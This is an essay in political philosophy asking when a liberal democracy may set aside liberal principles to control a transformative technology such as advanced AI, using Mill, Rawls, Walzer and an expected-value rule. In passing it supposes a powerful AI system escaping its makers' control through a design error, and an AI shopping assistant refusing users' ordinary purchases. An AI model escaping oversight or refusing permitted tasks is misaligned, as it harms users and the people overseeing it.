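# Can a Liberal Democracy Justify Exceptions to Its Principles When a Transformative Technology Is at Stake?

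## What would count as an exception to liberal principles

A liberal democracy is a state whose citizens choose their government in free elections and whose laws limit what that government, and the majority behind it, may do to any one person. Most definitions require both elections and limits, because a majority can vote to silence a minority, and an unelected ruler can leave people's speech and religion alone. Our World in Data's *Liberal democracy index* (2026), which republishes ratings from the V-Dem research project in Gothenburg, measures constitutionally protected civil liberties, the strength of the rule of law, the independence of courts and the effectiveness of checks on the executive, along with the quality of elections.

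Governments of liberal democracies have often claimed that a danger, usually a war, entitled them to temporarily set aside some liberal principles. Nuclear weapons gave this claim a new form after 1945, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it. To judge the claim, one has to know what a given measure would set aside, and people who argue about it often disagree on that.

### The principles and the technology

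An exception is a measure that sets aside one of four liberal principles, as opposed to a law that limits conduct in ways the principles already allow. The first principle protects basic individual liberties, including freedom of thought, conscience, speech and association, and the safety of one's own person. The second is the rule of law, under which officials as well as citizens act under public rules, and independent courts settle disputes about what the rules require. The third is equal political rights, which give every adult citizen one vote and the same right to stand for office. The fourth is that power is divided and answerable, so that no person or body holds all of it, and citizens can find out what their rulers have done and remove them.

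A technology is transformative if it can change who holds power or whether a society survives. Nuclear weapons changed who holds power and put the survival of societies in doubt, and advanced AI may do either. A badly designed car can kill many people, but the courts, regulators and voters survive to learn from the deaths. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, describe the most extreme case, a catastrophe that permanently destroys people's ability to act on a sense of justice or to pursue their own idea of a good life. Their definition covers both extinction and a system of universal oppression from which nobody could recover, so a measure taken to prevent one catastrophe could help cause another.

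Whether a technology belongs in this class is open to argument. *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy for a future with very powerful AI, examines the forecast that AI could let a single institution gain uncontested military and economic dominance. It points out that no entity in history has held such a position, and that liberal institutions have already survived industrialisation, electrification and the atomic age. That record is some evidence against panic, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that differs from its predecessors in the relevant way. The two sides disagree about whether AI differs in that way.

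### Two rules for limiting liberty

The older of the two rules is the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may use force on an adult against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Society may argue or plead with a person for their own good, but may not compel them. Preventing harm to others is required to justify force, but does not always justify it. For example, whoever wins a competitive examination harms the losers, and society rightly allows that harm.

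Mill did not think the principle protected commerce from regulation. He held that selling to the public is a social act, so society has jurisdiction over it, and he counted rules against adulterated goods and rules to protect workers in dangerous trades as legitimate in principle. He favoured free trade on separate grounds, because it usually worked better. Poison was the hard case, because people buy it for useful purposes as well as for murder. Mill would have required the seller to label the bottle and record the buyer's name, the quantity, the time and the stated purpose. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate from every buyer, because that would make poison expensive for everyone and sometimes impossible to get.

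In giving that example, Mill warned that the power to prevent crime is far easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom can fairly be described as making some offence easier. The warning is especially relevant to transformative technology, because if a catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it, all control has to come beforehand and so relies on the kind of power Mill distrusted most.

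The American philosopher John Rawls set a narrower test. In his main work, *A Theory of Justice*, he wrote that "the basic liberties can be restricted only for the sake of liberty" (quoted in Taylor's *The Priority of Liberty*). Mill's principle allows any sort of harm to others to be considered as a reason for restricting liberty, whereas Rawls's rule does not allow a basic liberty to be restricted for gains in wealth or efficiency. Pomona College's student handout *Rawls on liberty* (2006) gives the two permitted cases: a less extensive liberty must strengthen the whole system of liberty that everyone shares, and a less than equal liberty must be acceptable to the people who end up with less.

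In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) explained that the rule protects a short list of liberties, close to the one above, and gives no special weight to liberty in general. A state may not deny a group the vote because its members would block policies needed for growth, and it may not run a discriminatory draft in wartime on the ground that this is the least disruptive way to raise an army. Rawls also distinguished restricting a liberty from regulating it. The chair of a debate can make speakers take turns without restricting free speech, since not everyone can speak at once, but forbidding a doctrine would restrict it. Regulations must leave the "central range of application" of each liberty intact.

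Rawls argued that only a constitutional crisis, in which free institutions can no longer work or take the steps needed to save themselves, could justify suppressing political speech. An emergency, in which a country faces serious injury or even destruction, is not enough. He imagined a democracy, locked in military rivalry with an autocratic power, whose citizens consider giving up the use of nuclear weapons and cutting their stock unilaterally. The decision might be highly dangerous, but Rawls thought this was the very reason citizens must be free to discuss it, and that the government must carry it out if they properly decide on it. He objected for the same reason to a formula that the US Supreme Court adopted in *Dennis* (1951), under which judges weigh the gravity of an evil, discounted by its improbability, against the invasion of free speech. Under that formula, even a remote danger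 can justify silencing people if it is large enough, and people attribute the largest possible dangers to transformative technologies.

Rawls admitted that he had no systematic account of where an emergency ends and a constitutional crisis begins, but he thought people could usually tell from historical cases. He held that the United States had never had such a crisis, even during the Civil War elections of 1862–64. This is a judgement about what the war required, since Lincoln's government did suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, and army officers did close newspapers.

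Rawls's rule also allows a restriction that prevents a greater loss to the basic liberties, "either directly or indirectly", and human extinction would end those liberties for everyone. Porter and Gibbons argue that people choosing principles of justice without knowing which generation they belong to would care greatly about humanity's survival. Such people would doubt that democracy always protects it best, given how little voters know and how short a view elected politicians take, so they would have a reason not to make equal political rights a requirement of justice. Porter and Gibbons keep the other basic liberties, say that this reason may not be decisive, and do not claim to know of a system that would do better. Still, their argument shows that Rawls's rule, though it excludes exceptions made for prosperity or national prestige, cannot by itself rule out one when humanity's survival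 is at stake.

### Regulation, built-in limits and exceptions

Measures that limit what people may do fall into three kinds. *Ordinary regulation*, such as building codes and speed limits, sets public, general conditions on an activity without restricting the central range of any basic liberty.

A *built-in limit* can intrude much more deeply on someone's life, but only on conditions that the right itself sets. The standard example is a home search under a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and, in the same sentence, requires a warrant to have probable cause, a sworn statement, and a specific description of the place to be searched and what is to be seized. If the police search a home on those terms, the householder loses some privacy but has no complaint of principle, because the right never ruled out all searches.

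A measure is a real *exception* if it does something a right forbids even after the right's limits are taken into account, or if it takes a decision away from the court, legislature or electorate that should have made it. A government may make an exception openly, for example by derogating from a human-rights treaty (declaring a temporary suspension of some of its duties under it), or without admitting it. An exception is not necessarily wrong, but classifying a measure as one determines how much its defenders have to prove.

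**A law requiring safety tests before a product is released** is ordinary regulation. It governs trade, which Mill placed within society's jurisdiction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996, revised February 2026) notes that most classical liberal economists of the nineteenth century accepted the licensing of professionals and health, safety and fire rules. The firm can read the law, challenge it in court and campaign for its repeal. The law might not be ordinary regulation if no product could pass the test, because it would then amount to a prohibition, and Mill treated measures that make a commodity impossible to obtain as questions about the buyer's liberty. The bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 to ban superintelligence raises that question directly. The law's status would also be in doubt if the product were a newspaper, or software whose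 output is political argument, because a duty to get approval first begins to look like prior restraint, the official vetting of what people may publish. Rawls counted freedom from prior restraint, except in special cases, among the fixed points of free political speech.

**A secret order to withdraw a product** may take from the firm the same right to go on selling that a public recall would, and need not involve any basic liberty. The secrecy makes the order an exception, because it sets aside the rule of law and answerable power. The firm cannot contest reasons it cannot learn, and citizens cannot hold anyone responsible for an order they do not know exists. The republican tradition of thought about freedom explains why this is wrong even when the officials are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree when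 subject to another's arbitrary power, whether or not the other ever uses it. An order based on confidential evidence would come much closer to a built-in limit if a judge reviewed it and the government published it after a fixed delay.

**Continuous monitoring of everyone** is an exception to the individual liberties. A warrant requires a reason to suspect a particular person and a description of what the police may look for. Universal monitoring meets neither condition, even if its defenders present it as many small searches, and once the state searches everyone all the time, the rule limiting searches no longer forbids anything. Mill's poison register, by contrast, covers only the people who buy a dangerous article. By the same reasoning, a register of who buys dangerous pathogens or the largest AI computing clusters could be ordinary regulation. Defenders of monitoring could reply that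 someone who is watched but never stopped can still do everything he could do before. This reply has some force if liberty is the absence of actual interference, but little on Pettit's view, since the watchers could interfere whenever they chose.

**A private group imposing its plan on the world** violates equal political rights and accountable power more completely than any of the government measures, even if no statute forbids its steps. Goldstein and Salib describe a version in which a few people with good morals seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. This would still be an exception, despite their good morals. Mill disliked Mormon polygamy and thought it a step backwards, yet he denied that "any community has a right to force another to be civilised" and said that those who objected could send missionaries. (Elsewhere he allowed despotism over peoples he called barbarians,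 provided it improved them.) A group that publishes its plan and argues for it is exercising its liberties, not making an exception to liberal principles.

A company whose product shapes what other people can do falls between arguing and seizing power. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask when the people who choose an AI system's values coerce its users. They consider an AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. If customers can easily use another assistant or walk to the shop, they are no more coerced than customers of a vegan supermarket. If the assistant has become the only practical way to shop, its makers are restricting other people's freedom. So a company can go from running a business to imposing a plan without changing its policy, because the alternatives have disappeared.

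### Why people dispute the label

An exception to liberal principles needs an extraordinary justification, while ordinary regulation needs only a decent reason and a majority. This gives both sides a motive to misdescribe a measure. Proponents tend to call their measure ordinary regulation, and opponents tend to call any regulation an exception. Mill complained in 1859 that, because people had no recognised principle for judging government interference, they wrongly called for it about as often as they wrongly condemned it.

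The disagreement is only partly tactical. Liberals hold that every legal constraint needs a justification, and classical liberals, who treat private property and free exchange as part of liberty, have a sincere reason to see more at stake in a licensing rule than Rawls would. But requiring the state to justify its constraints does not create a basic right to build and sell whatever one likes. Rawls advised keeping the list of basic liberties short because every addition weakens the ones that matter most. If the freedom to sell an untested product ranks with freedom of conscience, governments will routinely override basic liberties, and calling a freedom basic will no longer protect anyone.

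The opposite error is to judge a plan by its general description. Goldstein and Salib call some proposals for the far future "faint-heartedly liberal" because they sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice. One of their examples is the "long reflection", a period, perhaps of centuries, in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible. They suspect that keeping the world static for that long would require someone to block even modest economic growth. It is safer to classify a plan by what officials would have to do day to day to make it work.

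### The two arguments for an exception

The *safety argument* is that an exception is needed to prevent the technology from causing a catastrophe. The harm would be irreversible, so society cannot proceed by trial and error; legislatures and courts are too slow, too poorly informed or too fixed on the next election to act in time; someone must therefore have the power to act without them. Goldstein and Salib find ideas that could support this argument in recent writing on AI, which describes the path to a good future as narrow and small errors as possibly permanent, though they add that the writers rarely advocate openly illiberal policies. The argument depends most on its claim about legislatures and courts, because a person can accept all its claims about the danger and still think that a public statute would deal with it.

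The *competition argument* is that an exception is needed because a worse power will otherwise get the technology first. The feared loss is liberty itself, taken by a foreign autocracy or a reckless rival, so the argument appears to meet Rawls's condition that liberty may be traded only for liberty. An older version appears in Mill, who thought that close control of private life "may have been admissible" in small ancient republics that were surrounded by powerful enemies and could not wait for the slow benefits of freedom. Goldstein and Salib attribute the present version to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that a short race over AI may permanently decide who controls the future. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also fears such a rival but would limit the response. He would have democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more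 like their autocratic adversaries.

Once it is clear which principle a measure sets aside, both arguments have to pass the same tests. There must be a moral ground for setting the principle aside, and a disaster large and likely enough for that ground to apply. A less illiberal measure must not be enough. If the exception is justified by the threat of a rival, it must actually keep the technology out of worse hands. The person who declares the exception needs the authority to do so, and must be able to explain the reasoning to the people who will live under it. The remaining tests concern the strategy's unstated assumptions and the date on which the exceptional power ends.

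## Moral grounds for setting a principle aside

Most philosophical writing on when a principle may give way comes from the ethics of war, and its standard case is the deliberate killing of civilians. Hardly anyone who wants an exception for a dangerous technology proposes anything so terrible, but the two problems have the same structure. In both, an official can prevent a disaster only by violating a right, often one held by people who have done nothing to lose it. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, see no special problem here, because the official only has to compare outcomes. The problem arises for deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome, and most liberals think this about violating at least a few rights.

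### Absolutism

An absolutist holds that certain acts are wrong whatever would follow from refusing to do them. International law takes this view of torture. *Torture, Necessity, and Supreme Emergency* (Calo, 2009) explains that no emergency allows a state to suspend the right not to be tortured. The obvious objection is that an absolutist would let a city be destroyed rather than break a rule. Cook, whose thesis defends a more moderate view, observes that some absolutists accept this and argue that it does not undermine their position.

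Refusing to set a right aside can be defended by looking at what rights are for. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz points out that people find free speech and freedom of conscience easy to accept because these usually serve the public good as well. The harder test of a right comes when honouring it makes people worse off. If it gave way in every such case, it would protect people only when they hardly needed it. In a passage that Calo quotes, Kutz says that necessity does override some rights, but that lawyers have been wrong to assume it can override all of them. For example, a lost hiker may break into a locked cabin to survive a storm, but that does not mean he may torture the owner for the key.

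The absolutist can also argue that people are likely to misjudge when an exception applies. In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, Primoratz (2010) reports the philosopher Stephen Nathanson's view that people tend to see any urgent threat as the ultimate one. Many Americans would have found the words "supreme emergency" apt after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though the attacks came nowhere near threatening the country with extermination or enslavement. If officials misjudge emergencies this badly, a rule without exceptions may do less harm than a rule with one, even if it requires the wrong action on some very rare occasion. This is a strong argument about which rule to adopt, but a weaker one about what to do on that rare occasion, because it rests on the likelihood of error and someone might have excellent evidence that this time there was none.

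Absolutism is also plausible only for a short list of acts, since two absolute duties could conflict and leave an official with no permissible option. Someone who would never authorise torture may still think that a government could confine healthy people or delay an election in a bad enough epidemic. An absolutist can therefore rule out a few measures entirely, but needs a further account to judge secrecy, surveillance and the bypassing of legislatures.

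### Supreme emergency

The political theorist Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, borrowed the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill. *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2004) credits Walzer with the first full development of the idea. In a supreme emergency, the danger must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Walzer thinks people at war often treat imminence alone as enough. Stanley Baldwin, the British politician, wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that what is permitted depends on what defeat would mean. An indemnity and some lost territory would not justify attacks on the innocent. Only something like the murder of millions would, and then only if no other means of fighting and winning remains.

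Britain's bombing of German cities is his test case. In June 1940 the air force's orders forbade indiscriminate bombing. After the German raid on Coventry that November, crews were ordered to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 they were to aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. The declared purpose was to destroy civilian morale. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's adviser, thought raids on working-class housing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. The bombing killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

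Walzer nevertheless thinks the decision was defensible when Churchill's government made it. From the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, German armies were winning everywhere, and the bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon. They could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. They therefore could not reasonably aim at anything smaller than a fairly large city. Walzer describes the choice as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". He says leaders must make the wager if they have studied the case, taken the best advice, looked for alternatives and kept hysteria and self-interest out of their judgement. He declines to put figures on the odds, which he does not think anyone could have calculated.

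By July 1942 the excuse no longer applied. Churchill himself said that month that Russian resistance and American entry into the war had opened other ways of winning. He still continued the bombing, and most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after that date. The air force's defenders now argued that bombing cities would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer rejects this argument even if the calculation is right, because the doctrine covers only acts that prevent a disaster, not acts that bring victory sooner or with fewer deaths.

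Walzer's treatment of Hiroshima adds that a government cannot plead an emergency it could end by changing its own policy. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, argued that the atomic bomb averted a far greater slaughter. But the United States was itself threatening that slaughter by firebombing Japanese cities and insisting on unconditional surrender. Walzer says the Americans owed Japan an attempt at negotiation first. The same limit is a problem for anyone who wants exceptional powers to control a technology while continuing to develop it as fast as possible. The bomb project had a better claim to an emergency when it began, since many of its scientists were refugees who feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. Walzer dates the end of their emergency to November 1944, when they learned that Germany had made little progress, but by then they no longer controlled the project.

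Rawls adopted the doctrine in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), with similar dates. He thought the exemption could possibly have applied to Britain from the fall of France until the Soviet Union had beaten off the first German assault in late 1941, or at the latest until the battle of Stalingrad ended in early 1943. He thought the bombing of Dresden in February 1945 came far too late to qualify, and that the war with Japan never did. He justified the exemption on the grounds that Nazism threatened civilised life everywhere and that the future of constitutional democracy was at stake. This resembles the constitutional crisis he required before a government could suppress political speech at home.

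### Vague, partial to states, or too permissive

Primoratz finds four different kinds of emergency in Walzer's writings. In descending order, they are a threat to morality itself, the barbarism that threatened much of Europe, the extermination or enslavement of one nation, and a threat to the "survival and freedom" of a political community. The last could describe a state that merely loses its independence. Primoratz finds the idea of a threat to morality itself unintelligible, since even prisoners and guards in the Nazi and Soviet camps continued to reason and act morally. Nathanson objects that the broad versions are too emotional to guide anyone, and that the narrow one does not fit Walzer's own example of Britain, which was not facing extermination or enslavement.

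Another critic, C.A.J. Coady, asks why only states should enjoy the exemption. Walzer originally excused a government's terror bombing but ruled out any excuse for terrorism by stateless groups. Yet if the survival of a community is what matters, an insurgent movement may represent one too. And if insurgents qualify, Coady asks, why not a huge corporation on which many people's lives depend? He means this as a warning that the exemption is persuasive only because it is so rare and that each new claimant weakens it, so he would grant it to nobody. Walzer later allowed that a stateless group facing genocide might have the excuse, though he said no recent terrorist campaign had met the condition. Primoratz agrees about stateless peoples but thinks one can consistently refuse corporations, because a people gives its members a framework for the whole of life and a shared past and future.

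Primoratz's remedy is to shorten the list. He would consider attacks on civilians only to prevent a "moral disaster", meaning the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. He leaves out enslavement, partly because enslaved people can still hope for freedom. That reason would fail if a technology let a tyranny make itself permanent. Porter and Gibbons group this kind of oppression with extinction.

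Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer against the charge that his doctrine is too permissive. He finds it troubling but tightly limited, and consistent with Walzer's view of the value of political community. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, asks whether the enemy may invoke the doctrine too. If any country that sincerely believes its survival is at stake may do so, two rivals can each set their principles aside because of the other. Waldron answers that Walzer was thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes are so high that the conditions for ordinary restraint no longer hold, not proposing to amend the laws of war. On that reading, nobody should copy the doctrine into a statute as a standing permission.

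The condition of imminence is hardest to apply when the danger is a technology that will not go away. Walzer wrote that, with nuclear weapons, "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition", and he excused the threat of nuclear retaliation on that basis. But he also wrote that supreme emergency is never a stable position and that we must take risks to escape from it. Henry Shue (2004), in *Liberalism: The Impossibility of Justifying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, defends this second view against the first. He has good reason to, because a permanent emergency would turn a narrow excuse into an ordinary way of governing.

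The philosopher Brian Orend agrees with Walzer that desperate states will do terrible things, but he denies that they can be right to do them. He argues that a country in a supreme emergency has no permissible options, because it would wrong its own people by letting them die and wrong others by killing them. Survival instinct takes over, and extreme duress can at most excuse the act. Orend compares the country to a man who grabs a bystander as a shield against a murderous attack. Primoratz objects that governments do not decide to bomb cities this way. They deliberate in committees, with papers and advice, and would exclude a minister who was acting out of terror. The objection is stronger for a technology whose dangers people have been discussing for years.

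### Threats without an enemy

Walzer's examples all involve an enemy, unlike a pandemic or a laboratory accident. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, asks whether the doctrine can apply to such cases. He distinguishes malicious threats from all others, including natural disasters and harms that people cause unintentionally, whether or not they are to blame. If a powerful AI system escaped its makers' control because of a design error, the resulting harm would be unintentional in this sense.

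His main example is a thought experiment about poor farmers who live so close to their pigs and ducks that new strains of influenza keep emerging among them. One strain now threatens to nearly wipe out other communities. The farmers are an innocent threat because they know nothing of this, and there is no time to teach them. The only way to stop the virus is to do something to them that would normally be morally wrong, such as isolating them or force-feeding them drugs that have gruesome and sometimes lethal side effects.

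Sandin concludes that a version of Walzer's doctrine extends to this case. In a later essay, Walzer defined a supreme emergency as imminent danger to "our deepest values and our collective survival", and a virus or a flood can destroy a community as surely as an army can. The farmers are innocent, but Walzer had insisted that most of the people bombed in Germany were too, and that they had the same rights as French civilians, whom the British would have found it much harder to kill deliberately.

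But Sandin doubts that the doctrine is defensible in either setting. Communities and ways of life have disappeared throughout history without morality disappearing too. The doctrine also places the community above the number of people in it, which can justify appalling acts. Suppose a small community could save itself only by a measure that killed a far larger number of people, scattered so thinly across the world that no other community came to an end. The doctrine seems to permit the measure, because only the small community's survival is at stake.

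Walzer forbids a remedy that would bring about a worse disaster. Sandin replies that people in an emergency are in a poor position to know whether their remedy would do so. The scientists who built the atomic bomb considered whether an explosion might set off a chain reaction through the whole atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it could not, but an error would have done far more harm than the war. The same worry applies to any drastic remedy that relies on untried technology to counter a technological danger.

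Orend's account extends more easily, because the instinct to survive works the same way whether or not anyone is attacking. He gives five rules for people driven by it: act only as a last resort, declare your plans publicly, ask the international community for help, act with the real aim of survival, and have a reasonable chance of success. Orend presents these as rules of prudence, since he thinks no morally permissible option remains. Sandin tests them on the farmers and finds that most are not prudent at all. A public announcement might send the farmers into hiding and spread the disease. It would be prudent for a community facing near-certain death to try a drug with a tiny chance of working, since it has nothing better. The objection to doing so is moral, because the farmers would be harmed for so little gain. Only the rule about aiming at survival is plainly prudential.

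Sandin adds that the other rules are sensible as moral rules but reduce to weighing harms against benefits. He may concede too little here. A deontologist can insist on last resort because a government that violates someone's rights unnecessarily wrongs that person, even if the violation does more good than harm. So the rules can be defended without Orend's theory, and several reappear in later tests for exceptions. Sandin concludes that we should be extremely wary of appeals to supreme emergency, especially where there is no enemy.

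### Thresholds

Supreme emergency is one instance of a more general view, threshold deontology, which holds that a moral prohibition stands until the harm from obeying it reaches some very high level. The legal philosopher Michael Moore gave the view its best-known statement, and *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) is its best-known criticism. Suppose the threshold for killing one innocent person is a thousand lives. An official may not kill her to save 999 people, but may, and perhaps must, kill her to save a thousand.

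Alexander objects that nothing explains why the threshold is a thousand rather than nine hundred or two thousand. A deontologist who picks any figure seems to be using one theory below it and a rival theory above it. The verdicts near the threshold are also strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives an example drawn from Alexander. With 999 people in danger, the official may not kill the innocent woman. But if he drags a bystander into danger, the total reaches a thousand and he may kill her, which saves everyone in danger, including the bystander.

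It is also unclear what rule applies above the threshold. If only the number of lives counts once a thousand people are at risk, the official may kill 999 to save them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong right to life. If instead the official must save a thousand people for each one killed, a measure that killed ten million would need to save ten billion, more people than are alive.

Moore answers the charge of arbitrariness by pointing out that heaps exist even though nobody can say how many stones make one. We can be sure that saving two people does not justify torturing one, and that saving a city might, without knowing where between them the answer changes. This deals with vagueness, but Alexander's deeper complaint is that the threshold is foreign to the theory and was added to rescue it from counterexamples. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a collection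 edited by Heidi Hurd, replies that whether the threshold is foreign depends on how deontologists understand the strength of duties. If some duties are stronger than others, so that it takes more to outweigh the duty not to kill than the duty to keep a promise, then asking what would outweigh a duty is part of understanding it.

A deontologist can also answer the example of the extra person: endangering someone to obtain a permission is itself a wrong, and the official should not be allowed to benefit from it. This answer does not help if the thousandth person wanders into danger by accident, but any threshold will make some case depend on one person. In politics, the more serious problem is that the number of people in danger is a forecast, and an official just short of the threshold has a motive to revise it upwards.

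The most useful version of threshold deontology for exceptions to liberal principles is the sliding scale described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which graver wrongs have higher thresholds. Killing civilians might require the prospect of a people's extermination, while withholding a document from the public for six months would require much less. Without a scale like this, we could learn almost nothing about secrecy or surveillance from the literature on bombing. The drawback is that a sliding scale begins to resemble consequentialism with extra weight on the harm the agent causes, and a government that makes slightly larger exceptions each time may never notice that it has crossed a moral line.

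Another reply to Alexander ties the threshold to the purpose of the prohibitions, so that a principle gives way only to prevent damage that tends to destroy the institution of morality itself. Sandin reports that the philosopher Christopher Toner thinks this is probably how to interpret Walzer's doctrine. The political equivalent would be Rawls's rule that liberty may be restricted only for the sake of liberty. Tying the threshold to this purpose gives a reason for setting it there, but someone still has to judge when the institution is in danger.

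### Dirty hands

Whichever ground an official relies on, the question of what he owes the people he has harmed remains. The tradition of thought known as the problem of dirty hands holds that an act can be right and still do wrong to the people it harms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, the tradition goes back to Machiavelli, and its modern form comes from *Political Action* (1973) by Walzer, who took the name from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

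Walzer imagines a politician who has campaigned against torture and wins office during a colonial war. He must first decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs set to explode within a day are hidden in apartment buildings. He gives the order, still believing that torture is always wrong. In Walzer's view, he has done what his office required, and he is also guilty. He should feel more than the sadness of a soldier who kills in a just war, because the soldier has done nothing wrong. Walzer writes of the moral politician, "It is by his dirty hands that we know him", since a man who cared only about politics would pretend that his hands were clean.

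Utilitarians, the consequentialists who aim at the greatest total welfare, find this confused. If the order was right, they say, the politician has nothing to be guilty about, though feeling guilty may usefully keep him from giving such orders lightly. Walzer answers that a politician who came to believe his guilt was merely useful would stop feeling it, and the people who most needed restraint would lose it. Absolutists have the opposite complaint, that an act is hardly prohibited if one ought to commit it. Primoratz thinks the paradox is unnecessary. In his view, when two serious duties conflict, we should follow the weightier one and regret breaking the other, and talk of dirty hands adds little to that.

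The idea of dirty hands differs from full justification and from excuse in what it implies about how others should treat the official afterwards. Suppose a health minister forcibly confines a healthy village and so stops a deadly epidemic. If she was *fully justified*, the villagers suffered a misfortune but nobody wronged them, and she can defend her decision with a clear conscience. If she has only *an excuse*, the confinement was a mistake or a crime, but panic or pressure made her less responsible for it, and no minister should do it again. If she has *dirty hands*, she was fully responsible and chose correctly, and another minister in her position should do the same, but the villagers still have a claim against her government, which owes them at least an admission that it wronged them. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Walzer cites, suggests that breaking a rule for good reasons may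 leave a duty to make reparations.

Walzer also says that a moral rule remains in force when officials override it. Calo uses this point to distinguish Walzer from lawyers who would let an official plead necessity in court. Some of those lawyers still want torture to remain illegal, whereas Alan Dershowitz proposes warrants that would legally authorize it. For Walzer, the official acts outside the law and must then submit to judgement by a court or, as some later writers propose, by the public.

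This requires officials to be reluctant beforehand, and for better reasons than squeamishness. They must call the act wrong when it would be more comfortable to call it necessary, and then accept a penalty they do not set themselves. Walzer is suspicious of leaders who tell us they agonized over their decisions, since a man who chooses his own punishment may be a hypocrite. He wants a definite penalty for a definite crime, but admits that no obvious authority exists to impose it.

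Britain's treatment of its bomber crews is the nearest Walzer comes to a real example of a country reaffirming a rule it had broken, and it is not an encouraging one. After the war Arthur Harris, who had directed the bombing, received no peerage, unlike other well-known commanders. Westminster Abbey put up a plaque to the dead of Fighter Command but none to the bomber crews, who had suffered far heavier losses. Walzer thinks this refusal to honour them helped reaffirm the rule against killing civilians. But these men had carried out their orders, while Churchill, who was ultimately responsible for the policy, never admitted that it had been wrong. Walzer says Churchill should have told the country what wrong had been done to secure its survival.

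## How large and how likely a disaster would have to be

Anyone who says a danger justifies an exception has already roughly estimated how large and how likely the danger is, and has judged that the exception will do less harm than it prevents. Walzer would not put figures on the odds that Churchill's government faced, but writing the estimate down lets other people check it. The rule below covers only outcomes, so satisfying it is not enough for anyone who thinks rights matter in themselves. But an exception that fails it cannot be defended by pointing to the danger.

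### A break-even rule

On outcomes alone, an exception pays only if:

p × r × D > c + a × T

The left side is the loss the measure can be expected to prevent. Here p is the chance of the disaster if the government does nothing exceptional, r is the share of that chance the measure removes, and D is how bad the disaster would be. On the right, c is the loss of liberty the measure is certain to cause, a is the added chance that the exceptional power leads to an entrenched tyranny, and T is how bad that tyranny would be.

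To illustrate the rule with invented figures, let D be 100, T be 60 and c be 1, and suppose the measure halves the danger. If the chance of disaster is 20%, the measure prevents an expected loss of 10. Subtracting the certain cost leaves 9, so the measure fails once the risk of tyranny, a, passes 15%. If the chance of disaster is only 5%, the measure prevents an expected loss of 2.5, which leaves 1.5 after the cost, and it fails once a passes 2.5%.

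| Chance of disaster (p) | Expected loss prevented | Highest acceptable added risk of tyranny (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 15% |
| 10% | 5 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 2% | 1 | 0% |

The acceptable risk of tyranny falls faster than the danger does, because the public bears the certain loss c however large the danger is. When the danger is 2%, the measure's expected benefit only equals c, so any risk of tyranny means it does more harm than good.

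People who argue for exceptions tend to discuss p and D and can easily forget r, but a drastic measure against one laboratory achieves little if ten others continue. The hardest figure to estimate is a, and the best guide to it is the record of past emergency powers.

The rule ignores who is harmed. A value of 1 for c could stand for a slight nuisance to everybody or for the imprisonment of a few thousand innocent people, and the arithmetic would be the same. A threshold deontologist would treat the two differently, because on the sliding scale described earlier, a small surplus of benefit over harm might justify the nuisance, but only an enormous one would justify the imprisonment. The people harmed may also gain little from the measure, like Sandin's farmers, whom the authorities would force to take dangerous drugs mainly to save other communities.

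### Stakes large enough to swamp everything

Some writers count everyone who might ever live among the victims of human extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, report a low-end estimate of ten thousand trillion future people, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. Estimates that include simulated minds spread through space reach 1 followed by 58 zeros. On the low-end figure, a measure that cut the risk of extinction by one part in a billion would save ten million lives on average, and almost any loss of liberty looks small by comparison.

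The same thing happens in the invented example if D rises a millionfold and T stays at 60. The harm from a measure certain to end in tyranny would still be only 61, so lowering the chance of disaster by one in a million would be enough to justify it. A tiny reduction in the danger would therefore justify any exception.

The mistake is to count future generations on one side only. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would also take from those generations most of what made their future worth protecting. Porter and Gibbons class it as an existential catastrophe for that reason. If T rises a millionfold along with D, the measure fails once a passes about 17% when the chance of disaster is 20%, and about 4% when it is 5%. These limits are slightly looser than the original ones because c has become too small to matter. Enormous stakes can therefore outweigh ordinary restrictions on liberty,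 but they give no reason to disregard the risk of permanent tyranny. (Most tyrannies have fallen in the end, so someone who expects an ordinary dictatorship may reasonably set T far below D.)

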